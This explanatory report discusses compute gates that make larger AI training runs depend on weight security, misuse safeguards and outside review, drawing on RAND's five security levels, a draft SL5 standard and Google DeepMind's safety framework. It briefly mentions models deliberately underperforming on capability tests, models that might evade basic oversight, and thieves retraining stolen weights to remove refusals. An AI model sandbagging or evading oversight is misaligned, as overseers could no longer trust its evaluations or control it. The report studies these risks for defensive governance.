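# Weight security and misuse safeguards as conditions for training larger AI models

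## Why larger training runs might wait for security and safeguards

Developers train a large AI model by having computers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well and completes the tasks they set for it. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers, Thiergart (2025) described the weights as massive matrices that developers keep mostly in data centers, but sometimes also on researchers' laptops. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's restrictions. Training compute is the total calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. More training compute has generally produced more capable models, and forecasts in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggest that the largest runs could use 125 times as much by 2030.

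A compute gate would make that growth conditional by requiring a developer to meet set criteria before starting a larger training run. The criteria could concern the model alone, particularly whether it can do anything dangerous, or they could also cover the protections around it. Weight security means the technical, physical and personnel measures that keep weights from being stolen or copied. Misuse safeguards stop users from getting dangerous help from a model, for example through trained refusals, account monitoring, or classifiers (programs that flag dangerous requests and answers). The argument for including protections starts with theft, because a model that is safe to offer behind its developer's restrictions can still be dangerous if someone steals it.

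### How a gate would follow a halt

If a developer has stopped training, by choice or by order, a gate sets the terms for starting again. The developer states the size of the run it wants, and a reviewer checks whether the criteria are met. Approval covers only that increase in compute, so the next increase needs a new approval.

Several proposals contain parts of this procedure. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that when a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses certain work and other developers pause related work. They then analyze what the model can do, put precautions in place, and resume only once they reach set safety thresholds. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, likewise treats a complete pause as a stopgap until there are rules under which training can resume. OpenAI has already used such a hold.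 During its training pause of August 2026, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its largest planned run waited while staff validated safeguards at smaller scale.

*Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains the compute limits in MIRI's draft treaty. Under the draft, developers must declare any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and get approval in advance. A governance body monitors the run and may pause it. The treaty prohibits runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, the stages that refine a model after it has learned from text. Negotiators can change all of these figures.

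The main reason to use compute as the trigger is that a reviewer can know the amount before the model exists. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call the size of a run "sometimes a proxy for risk". They would ideally tie approval to a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, but they consider the field too immature for that. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* similarly describes compute as an imperfect measure, but one of the best available for identifying models that deserve closer scrutiny.

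The *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that training methods will use compute two to six times more efficiently each year. At that rate, a training run two years from now would achieve as much as a run with four to 36 times the compute today. A gate set at a fixed number of FLOP would therefore let through increasingly capable models unless someone kept lowering it. The spacing of gates also affects how much each review has to cover. Over a 125-fold increase in compute, a gate at every doubling would require about seven reviews, while a gate at every tenfold increase would require two, each covering a much larger jump in ability.

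### Testing the model and testing its protections

Capability criteria test what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a well-defended network, while protection criteria test whether a thief could take the model or a user could turn it to harm. How much protection a model needs depends on what it can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation group METR, lists a commitment to halt development if worrying capabilities appear before the matching protections are in place. To keep that commitment, a developer has to check both capabilities and protections.

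A model's performance on capability tests depends on the examples and prompts that testers choose, so testers struggle to show that it *cannot* do something. A model may also underperform on purpose, a behavior that *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) counts among the risks of internal use. Even perfect tests would be a poor basis for approval on their own, because the risk from a model depends on who controls it.

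A developer may find a dangerous ability in its model and decide that refusals, classifiers and account monitoring reduce the danger to an acceptable level. If someone then steals the weights, the classifiers and monitoring no longer apply, because they run on the developer's computers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that many safeguards reside in the weights themselves, so the refusals are copied too, but the thief can retrain the model on harmful examples until they disappear.

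Running a stolen copy also costs little compared with building the original. The research organization RAND (2024) put the reported training cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million and the cost of using such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief needs enough computing power to run the copy. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but it may be possible to infer this from the weights.

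The developer also cannot take back a model once its weights have leaked. It can fix or withdraw a flawed model that runs on its own computers. Once copies circulate, hosting sites can delete the ones they hold, but nobody can reach those on private machines. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, of an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time, and cites incidents at Meta and Mistral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of outright theft as of December 2025. This offers limited reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

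One objection is that theft matters less when anyone can download a model nearly as good. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the leading closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, were less than a year ahead of the leading downloadable ones on prominent benchmarks. The objection is reasonable for most models, and RAND itself sees no value in guarding copies of a model that is already public. It is weaker for a model with a dangerous ability that no downloadable model yet has, although even then security may delay the spread of that ability by only months. Thiergart adds that attackers who have caught up still have reasons to break in, because they could sabotage a rival's model or its training data.

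On this view, approval for a larger run would depend on three things in addition to the capability tests:

- Security: could the attackers who would want the next model steal its weights?
- Misuse safeguards: will they stop users from getting dangerous help by the time anyone uses the model?
- Outside confirmation: has someone other than the developer checked that both protections exist and work?

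Security needs outside confirmation because it is hard to judge from published documents. Companies cannot responsibly reveal all their defenses to the public, so a reviewer needs access. RAND also warns that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond its own company. The AI Futures Project would give outside assessors the same access as employees, but it expects companies to press them for favorable findings, a weakness that access alone does not fix.

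### When each protection must be working

Some protections are needed earlier than others. Weight security must work before training starts, because the developer periodically saves the weights during a run so that a hardware failure does not destroy the work, and someone could steal any of these saved copies, or checkpoints. Early checkpoints are of little use to a thief, but late ones are nearly as good as the finished model, and there is no obvious point at which they become worth stealing. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protection against the most capable states, therefore places training inside the isolated zone that protects the weights.

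Theft may be especially damaging at the end of pre-training, when the model has finished learning from text. Developers usually add refusals and other safety features in post-training, so someone who steals the model before then has no refusals to remove. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes pausing both before pre-training and after it. Developers also build and test most misuse safeguards during post-training. Isolation and monitoring, however, have to be ready before the reinforcement learning part of post-training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model earns rewards for completing tasks, often by running code and using tools, so it acts on computer systems before it is deployed.

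Developers next use the model internally, often well before the public hears of it. Employees may use it to write code or run experiments, and a malicious employee can do more damage with its help. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* also describes internal models as high-value targets for theft. Thiergart and colleagues expect that, as AI research becomes automated, developers will earn more from using their best models themselves than from selling access, so a model's value may even peak at this stage. Misuse safeguards therefore have to work from the first day of internal use and be suited to employees, such as limits on who may use the model and records of what they do with it.

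Releasing a model to customers lets many more people probe its safeguards. It also allows distillation, in which someone trains another model on the outputs and copies part of the original's abilities without access to its weights. If a customer runs the model on its own premises, the weights must be secured there too. If the developer publishes the weights, they can no longer be secured, and any safeguard must work even against people who are free to alter the model. That is much harder than making the same safeguard work on the developer's servers.

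Outsiders therefore need to confirm weight security before the run and misuse safeguards before internal use, so a single review just before release would come too late for both.

### Why the gate looks to the next model

A reviewer deciding whether to approve a larger training run has to judge its protections against a forecast of what the new model will be able to do. Tests of the current model cannot show this, and security that deters theft of the current model may not deter theft of a better one. For this reason, the AI Futures Project wants risk assessments to be forward-looking, and it suggests that companies may need a plan for a training run that "ends up more capable than expected".

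Forecasts of this kind are unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that experts disagree about whether progress will slow, continue or accelerate. A reviewer can respond by requiring more protection than the forecast suggests is necessary, or by approving smaller increases in training scale so that each forecast covers a smaller change. Waiting also has some value where defenses against theft are weak because, as the AI Futures Project notes, spending longer at lower levels of capability limits what competitors can steal.

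The bigger practical difficulty is that strong protections take years to put in place. Some improvements are quick, but others involve constructing shielded buildings, securing supply chains and screening staff, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that developers cannot add these at short notice. For example, the draft standard calls for AI chips that protect weights even when an attacker controls the computer around them, and current products do not meet this requirement. Such features take years to develop, so a developer has to approach chip makers while they are still designing the hardware.

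Security requirements may also limit how developers train models. Under the draft standard, each isolated zone must be within a single facility, and large transfers between zones must use encrypted physical media. According to the draft, this could make it infeasible to spread one training run across distant data centers. A developer that plans such a run before considering security may have to redesign it.

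RAND, whose five security levels rank protections by the attackers they should stop, generally advises developers to master one level before investing in the next. But it advises those who must move up several levels within a few years to identify the slow measures early and start them in parallel. IFP, a US policy institute, judges that protecting AI systems from hostile states is still years away. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* describes operators building data centers at an unprecedented rate. Any they finish without these protections may need an expensive refit.

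A gate could therefore delay two developers with equally capable models by very different amounts. One that started on security early might wait months, while one that starts only when the gate closes might wait years and would be under heavy pressure to abandon the rule if its rivals kept training. The obvious objection is that the early starter pays for defenses its models may never need. As a partial answer, the SL5 Task Force, the group behind the draft standard, wants developers to do the slow work now without committing to the full restrictions, so that by 2028 or 2029 they could switch to the highest level of protection within six months of deciding to.

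## RAND's five security levels

In 2024, RAND defined five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach the highest, SL5, by 2028 or 2029. When the report came out, some developers had already promised to match their security to the dangers of their models, but RAND found that they had not yet set out concrete measures. A compute gate needs a scale like this because a reviewer cannot decide whether a developer is secure enough for its next model unless they agree on what "secure" means.

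### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six government specialists in national security, six prominent figures from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at AI companies, and two specialists in insider threats. RAND used these interviews and published sources to compile a list of 38 ways to steal weights. It included an attack if it found evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought the attack new but likely, or if several experts vouched for real cases that remain secret.

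The 38 attacks fall into nine categories: running unauthorized code, compromising existing credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing the main security system, AI-specific attacks, nontrivial access to data or networks, unauthorized physical access, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence, which includes bribing, pressuring or planting employees. Attackers can often reach the weights through different categories of attack, so RAND warns that extra investment against one kind does not make up for weak defenses against another.

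RAND then sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and access behind a single operation. Each class can do everything the weaker classes can. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) kept these definitions when it extended the scale from weights to the methods developers use to build models.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Typical attackers |
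|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skills, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Hobbyists; hackers who attack at random |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, or an insider's access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
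| OC4 | 100 people from several relevant professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first |

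The attacker's budget rises only tenfold from OC3 to OC4, but the attacker also gains the powers of a state, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. The budget rises a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5.

The experts estimated how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score roughly represents the chance that the most capable attacker in the class could, in a single operation, carry out the attack against an average technology company with only basic protections and get closer to the weights by doing so. RAND showed the experts its tentative scores, asked for corrections, and then held workshops for them to debate the results.

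These scores largely determine where each countermeasure goes. A countermeasure belongs to the lowest level whose matching attacker class scores above 1 for the attack in question. If an attack scores 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3 but 3 for OC4, the defense against it enters the scale at SL4. SL5 includes it too, because each level contains all the measures of the levels below. Eight of the 38 attacks are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, and RAND suspects that many companies have never considered them. Besides using the scores, RAND repeatedly consulted the experts on how measures interact and where a system needs several layers of defense in case one fails.

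A score covers one attempt, but attackers can try again. For example, if each operation had a 2 percent chance of success, 100 independent operations would have an 87 percent chance of at least one success. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations each year, although they have many targets besides AI developers.

### What each level requires

A system at SL1 can likely stop amateurs (OC1). Employees log in with a password and a second factor, the company records who opened the weights and when, and its IT staff install most software updates within two weeks. Much of this comes with ordinary cloud services and commercial products. RAND considers SL1 adequate against only the most trivial attackers.

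SL2 is meant to stop professionals looking for an easy target (OC2). The developer keeps weights only on servers, never on laptops, and employees who work with them log in using physical security keys. An accredited outside firm has to try to break in before the developer may consider the system secure. Most of SL2 is well-known security practice applied everywhere, without exceptions. SL2 does not cover malicious employees, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks to a system at this level.

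At SL3, which should likely stop crime syndicates and insiders (OC3), the developer must assume the attacker already has some unexpected access or ability. Even trusted researchers can no longer read the weights directly, and they work with them through interfaces that make copying difficult. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people be able to copy the weights. Two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and two independent layers of security must protect the weights.

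One of the SL3 interfaces relies on a model's size to protect it. Researchers may run any code on the server that holds the weights, but the server limits how much data it sends out. In RAND's example the limit is 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year, so copying a one-terabyte model would take roughly 285 years. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief could manage with a tenth of the data or less, since compressed or partial copies may still work. Copying a tenth would take about 29 years. The method would fail if models small enough to copy quickly at that rate became dangerous.

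SL4 should likely stop most standard operations by the leading state attackers (OC4). States may know of many software flaws that nobody else has found, so the developer protects critical points with specialized hardware instead of relying on software and general-purpose hardware. One such measure is confidential computing, in which a chip protects data even while processing it. SL4 also raises the number of independent security layers to four. The security team needs experience with intelligence agencies, and the developer vets its investors.

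SL5 is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). The developer stores the weights on a completely isolated network, except for copies in use by customers, and nobody enters the area unsupervised. Eight independent layers of security must protect the weights to the standard the US government requires for some of its most sensitive Top Secret information. Engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to repair a critical system that has broken down.

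RAND says that systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" stop the attackers they are meant to stop, but only that a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. It also says its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, because security teams may reach the same result by other means. A rule that made SL4 a condition of approval would therefore need to define SL4 more exactly than RAND did. It would also need to specify which level a given model requires. RAND left that question open, and Google DeepMind has tried to answer it by matching levels to capabilities.

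### Time and government help for SL4 and SL5

In 2024, RAND judged that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible". Its list of SL5 measures left out any that would need novel research, but several of the listed measures had yet to be developed. In particular, developers lacked equipment that would let them serve customers while meeting SL5. RAND said a developer would probably need help from the national security community to implement every measure, and warned that some of the work could take years.

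SL4 looked achievable sooner. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step and that developers could adopt it in the near term, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024. Developers may also have to change how they set up data centers to reach SL4, which requires them to sacrifice far more convenience and efficiency than SL3 does.

Thiergart said in May 2025 that only SL5 would require industry and government to build a solution together. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies may also need government help with some SL4 measures for protecting research methods. The slowest SL5 requirements to meet are secure buildings, which need special construction and accreditation, and a supply of staff with security clearances. A company can pay for a building, but it cannot grant a government clearance or search the records that a government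 would search when vetting staff.

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, written later by the RAND study's first author, Nevo, proposes that the US government lead the work. It estimates that full-scale SL5 data centers would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and operate them in partnership with companies. The plan starts with small pilot facilities that can run models but not pretrain them, partly so that a developer has somewhere to move a model if, after training, securing it proves critical. This would help in an emergency, but it would not satisfy a gate that requires security before the run starts, since a thief could take late checkpoints before the move.

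Nevo doubts that companies will pay for this level of security on their own. Most of the harm from a theft would fall on other people, and a company that spends heavily on security while its rivals do not may fall behind them. Making security a condition of training for every leading developer would reduce this competitive disadvantage, while a promise by one company would not.

### The draft SL5 standard

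RAND's description of SL5 is a list of measures, most of them a sentence long. Thiergart and colleagues have begun turning it into a specification that engineers can implement. Their draft, version 0.1, is dated March 2026, and they posted it as a paper that May.

The SL5 draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An overlay keeps the original controls and adds instructions for a particular use. For example, one NIST control requires an organization to prevent information from leaving its systems and to test regularly whether any can get out. The draft adds that AI developers must physically limit how much data can flow out of the area that holds the weights. Organizations that already follow the catalogue can easily see what SL5 would add. The first version covers only measures with long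 lead times, so a developer that met all of it would still not reach SL5. Later versions will build on the controls that the US Department of Defense uses for its Impact Level 6.

The draft's largest departure from ordinary practice is that developers would train, study and internally use their most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Customers could not reach a model there over the internet. Thiergart had asked in 2025 whether companies could keep running models for users at SL5. RAND had assumed that models need to be available online, and the draft drops that assumption for the models it covers.

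Inside this network, the weights are kept in an isolated zone called a weight enclave. Only code that engineers have tested and cryptographically signed may run there, which rules out the interactive programming that researchers are used to. The limit on outgoing data works on the same principle as RAND's interface at SL3, but hardware enforces it, so it should hold even if an attack goes unnoticed. To stay within the limit, a developer could remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, or have the model send out only a plan for an experiment, which a weaker model outside would carry out.

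The buildings would follow the US government's rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. These rooms have shielding against stray radio signals and, where safety codes allow, no windows. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden. Staff enter one at a time through a pair of interlocking doors, and at least two people with the highest internal clearance must be present at all times. Under the draft, every job falls into one of five sensitivity levels, with stricter vetting at each higher level. People at the highest level face new screening every 13 months, intensive monitoring of their work on restricted systems, and restrictions after they leave the company.

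RAND's study dealt only with the theft and copying of weights, but the draft also aims to prevent sabotage. It therefore treats all incoming data as potentially hostile, and new training data must wait in a separate area until it passes screening. Thiergart and colleagues concede that no known screening method is reliable against sophisticated attackers, and they list this among their open questions. Another is staff vetting, because private companies may be unable to investigate people thoroughly enough to stop a state from placing an agent.

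Another open question for a compute gate is who should certify that a facility meets the requirements. Under the draft, the developer's own chief security officer or site manager does this. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. An outside reviewer could check a facility against the draft's requirements, but the draft does not require outside review.

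### What SL5 would cost in productivity

The draft describes many of the burdens on daily work but doesn't quantify them. Researchers would wait for tests and signatures before running code on the weights, travel to a secure room to use the most sensitive systems, and leave their phones outside. Thiergart argued in 2025 that AI companies could not simply copy government practice. In her view, dividing information as strictly as most US classified programs do would carry "prohibitive productivity costs", and US security clearances take too long. Many of the companies' technical staff are not US citizens, and few engineers would agree to move to a data center in the desert.

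Parts of the draft respond to these difficulties. The network may extend to secure offices in cities such as San Francisco, so researchers need not live near the data center. Developers would do their own vetting instead of waiting for government clearances. Outside the enclaves, AI models may run experimental code that has not passed full human review, as long as the code stays in a confined environment. These choices keep research moving but give up some security, because private vetting is weaker than the government's and each additional office must be guarded.

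The cost would rise further if developers tried to protect their research methods as strictly as their weights. A developer can keep weights in a few secure places, but a new training technique exists in code, documents and its users' memories, and a researcher could reveal it in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that the two highest levels of protection for methods would fundamentally change how a company operates. Their fourth level includes strict policies on international travel and reviews of employees' publications. Their fifth forbids remote work on the protected methods, restricts travel further and includes on-site living quarters.

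A gate that covers only weights would miss the theft of methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that stole two years of such progress could reach the same performance with about an eighth of the compute. It would still need chips, data and skilled engineers, whereas a thief with a finished model can use it immediately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore suggest that a developer might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and a lower level for its methods. But the rivals best able to use stolen methods already train large models, and they are the attackers a gate most needs to protect against.

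### Where developers stand

Developers rarely announce which level they have reached, so outsiders rely on estimates. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4, while some developers were at a much lower level. Her work with the companies' security staff gave her a better view than most outsiders have, but readers cannot check her estimate.

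In the same talk, Thiergart mentioned researchers' laptops. SL2 forbids keeping weights on them, which is a reason to treat even SL2 with caution. A developer could have nearly all the SL2 measures in place and still fail to reach the level because of one copy on a laptop. RAND lists less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways around an otherwise comprehensive defense.

Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility or security plan could both make full use of the most advanced AI systems and defend them against the top operations of the most capable states. The gaps in AI chips described in the draft standard suggest that this was still true in March 2026. For instance, some protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor, and commercial chip makers do not design their chips to resist physical attack.

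In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that most leading developers may already follow the practices in their two lowest levels, and that developers could probably begin on the third now, but they did not assign a level to any company. Their levels concern research methods, but each also includes RAND's measures for weights at the same level. Their assessment is therefore compatible with Thiergart's from 14 months earlier, although it is too tentative to show whether any developer had completed SL3 since then.

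If these estimates are roughly right, the leading developers could meet a gate set at SL3, while one set at SL5 would have stopped all of them. The effect of a gate at SL4 is the hardest to predict, because it would depend on how far the most advanced companies have come since 2025 and on what a reviewer accepts as SL4.

### Disagreement about state attackers

The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about what weaker attackers (OC1 to OC3) can do, but their estimates for stronger ones (OC4 and OC5) varied much more. They also agreed more about digital attacks than about attacks using physical access, supply chains or human intelligence, where states have the greatest advantage.

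The experts also disagreed more about the defenses at higher levels. They broadly agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain and differed over details at SL3, but at SL4 and SL5 they disagreed about the basic premise. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, including the most capable states, while others held that no system could significantly obstruct an OC5 operation. Requiring SL5 before a larger model is trained would cause years of unnecessary delay if the first group is right, and would let training go ahead with ineffective protection if the second is.

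Two of the disputes concern measures that the higher levels depend on. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless at most a few dozen people have access, while others found such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Some called limits on outgoing data incredibly useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and seriously harmful to legitimate work. The draft SL5 standard uses such a limit as its last line of defense for the weights. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet set the exact threshold, which depends on the model's size and how long the developer wants a theft to take.

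A later exercise suggests that professional background explains part of the disagreement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts about protecting research methods, starting with a workshop in May 2025. Several people from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing, shielded rooms and similar measures were worth the money, but most of those with experience in intelligence considered them essential. The intelligence specialists may know of attacks the others have never seen, though outsiders cannot examine secret evidence. These specialists may also overrate a threat they have spent their careers on.

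The scores are a matter of judgment. RAND describes them as a "center of mass" of opinion, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, and most commented on only a minority of the attacks. RAND also set aside opinions that contradicted known cases. It gives several reasons to think the results underestimate the threat. Capable states probably have methods that no outside expert knows about, and once a state has built its tools, using them against one more target takes few extra resources. RAND also assumed that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. A developer whose own government wanted the weights would find them much harder to protect.

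The scale is still useful for a gate. A reviewer who finds weights on a laptop, or a system that no outside firm has tested, can confidently reject a claim of SL2. RAND suggests using the lists this way, to see whether a developer consistently falls short of what experts expect. Confirming that a system would stop a leading intelligence service is a much stronger claim. RAND based its lists on interviews and literature, and did not test them by attacking systems built to each level. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which US government teams attack important AI systems with the methods of a hostile state, including methods that commercial testers cannot reproduce. These exercises would give reviewers better evidence about SL4 and SL5 than a checklist can.

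### How AI attackers change the levels

RAND describes its attacker classes by their people, time and money, and AI can replace some of each. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) gives the difficulty of assembling enough experts as one reason cyberattacks have rarely had broad and lasting strategic effects. If AI agents can do the work of those experts, a small group could run operations that used to require a large one. RAND based its scores on what was feasible in 2024 and warned that some could change substantially.

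One test shows how quickly this may be happening. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that both OpenAI models had compromised a simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately left a way in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

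On RAND's scale, $168 is well within an amateur's budget. The test does not show that amateurs can now steal weights, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. A developer at SL3 watches for unusual activity, and much of its protection comes from limiting what people with access can do. The test also provides little evidence about attacks involving guarded buildings or bribed employees. It does suggest that money and headcount are becoming less reliable indicators of the digital skill an attacker can bring.

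This also ties weight security more closely to misuse safeguards. Someone who has stolen the weights can remove the safeguards that an ordinary customer would have to get past before using such a model for an attack. The thief could then use the model to steal weights from another developer, perhaps one that had judged its own security sufficient. Once open-weight models have similar abilities, attackers could use them the same way without stealing a model first.

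Defenders can use AI too, for example to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. Nevo expects attackers to benefit sooner, because they can try a new tool immediately, while defenders often have to evaluate it, get approval and install it across critical systems. He does not treat this delay as inevitable. Unlike most defenders, an AI developer can also use its newest model on its own systems before anyone outside has access to it.

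A developer can drop a level without changing anything, which makes the levels harder to use in a compute gate. RAND defines SL2 as security that can likely stop most OC2 attackers. If AI makes an attack feasible for OC2 that used to require OC3, the matching defense moves from SL3 down to SL2 under the rule for assigning countermeasures. A developer that still has every measure on the 2024 SL2 list may then no longer meet SL2. A gate would have to put an expiry date on each finding about a developer's level, or have experts rescore the attacks whenever a new model substantially changes what attackers can do.

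## Google DeepMind's matching of security levels to capabilities

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, uses RAND's scale in its safety policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The framework lists dangerous abilities and recommends a security level for the weights of any model that reaches one. Version 3.1 came out on April 17, 2026, and was still the newest edition more than five months later, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026).

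### Which level for which ability

Google calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, it traces the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and identifies the minimum capabilities the model would need to do so. Three of the five thresholds concern misuse, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and two concern AI that speeds up AI research.

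| Threshold | What the model can do | Level | Google's main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift | Help attackers with low to medium resources cause severe harm | SL2+ | A leak could be highly damaging, but the attackers who gain most are unlikely to be capable thieves |
| Cyber uplift | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add severe harm | SL2+ | States may want the model, but defenders can automate and society can adapt |
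| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings | SL2+ | The harm comes more slowly, and social defenses are viable |
| AI research acceleration | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | SL3 | A thief could reach more powerful models sooner, but the model alone gives only part of the speed-up |
| AI research automation | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | SL4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon go far beyond the other thresholds |

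Google added SL2+ to RAND's scale. It combines SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states. Google's examples include background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team, a search of training data for signs of tampering, and a round-the-clock team that hunts for intruders. RAND assigns roughly these attackers to SL3. Google reserves some of the stronger barriers for SL3, such as controls that stop any one person from reaching the weights alone, so it does not promise that SL2+ will stop these attackers.

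Google also adopts the goals of RAND's levels but not their lists of concrete measures, so a reviewer has little to check. A company could claim SL2+ and still disagree with an inspector about nearly every measure.

Some of the reasons in the table are stronger than others. The CBRN argument is that the people the model would help most could not steal it. But a more capable group might steal it for another purpose and then sell it, publish it or lose control of it. The cyber argument relies on defenders adapting in time, but Nevo expects attackers to benefit from new tools first. For manipulation, Google concedes that the research is early and that the threshold may change substantially.

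The SL4 recommendation is harder to understand. A model that could replace any of Google's AI research teams would surely be a top priority for some states, and only SL5 is meant to withstand top-priority operations. Google warns that the theft of such a model could be catastrophic and accepts that protecting it may slow innovation, but it does not explain why it recommends only SL4. It may have done so because nobody knew how to build SL5 when Google first adopted the scale.

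Google may not be bound by any of this yet. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work. If that finding is right, Argon had not reached the SL3 threshold, and the framework called for SL2+ at most.

### How the recommendations changed

The first version, from May 2024, had thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, according to AGORA's summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. It offered a range of possible protections but didn't assign one to each threshold. Version 2.0, from February 2025, introduced a recommended security level for each threshold (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.0 added the manipulation threshold in September 2025, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation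 protection*.

Version 3.1 raised the security level for all three misuse thresholds from SL2 to SL2+. According to its change log, the purpose was to protect against insiders and non-state attackers. The log lists no change to the SL3 and SL4 levels for AI research. Google also introduced a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for models that could cause significant but not severe harm. It set one for CBRN weapons and one for models that might evade basic oversight, and it recommends no security level for either.

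### Security as a condition of further development

Google's test for whether a model's risk is acceptable is the part of the framework that most resembles a compute gate. Once a model reaches a critical threshold, its weights must have the recommended security, or security Google otherwise judges adequate, before Google develops it further or deploys it. Google requires misuse safeguards only before it offers the model to outsiders. It considers existing controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, sufficient against misuse by insiders. At the AI research thresholds, it also requires safeguards before high-risk internal uses, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research.

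The order is sensible, since someone can steal a model long before any customer uses it. The timing is weaker, because Google performs its full capability assessment before a new model's first external deployment and checks later versions for large changes after each post-training run. By then the training that produced the dangerous ability is over, and late checkpoints have already been exposed to theft. Google sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical ones for early warning, but it may choose the specific protections only once a model reaches a threshold, and some SL4 measures take years to build. The framework also ties no requirement to the size of the next training run.

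Google's wording gives it considerable discretion. Google itself decides whether security is adequate, and it may decide so if the security matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis that welcomes SL2+ as an improvement, criticizes the company for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Google says it tests its security infrastructure by trying to break in, but the framework gives no outside reviewer the power to block a model.

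### If other developers do not follow

Google describes each level as the minimum that the whole field should apply. It believes the recommendations "will only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them" and will otherwise have limited social value. It insists in particular that the whole field must adopt SL4.

Arithmetic supports Google's position when several developers have similar models. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each face an independent 20 percent chance of theft. The chance that a thief gets at least one of the five models is 67 percent. If one developer pays for expensive defenses that cut its own risk to 2 percent, the overall chance falls only to 60 percent, compared with 10 percent if all five do so.

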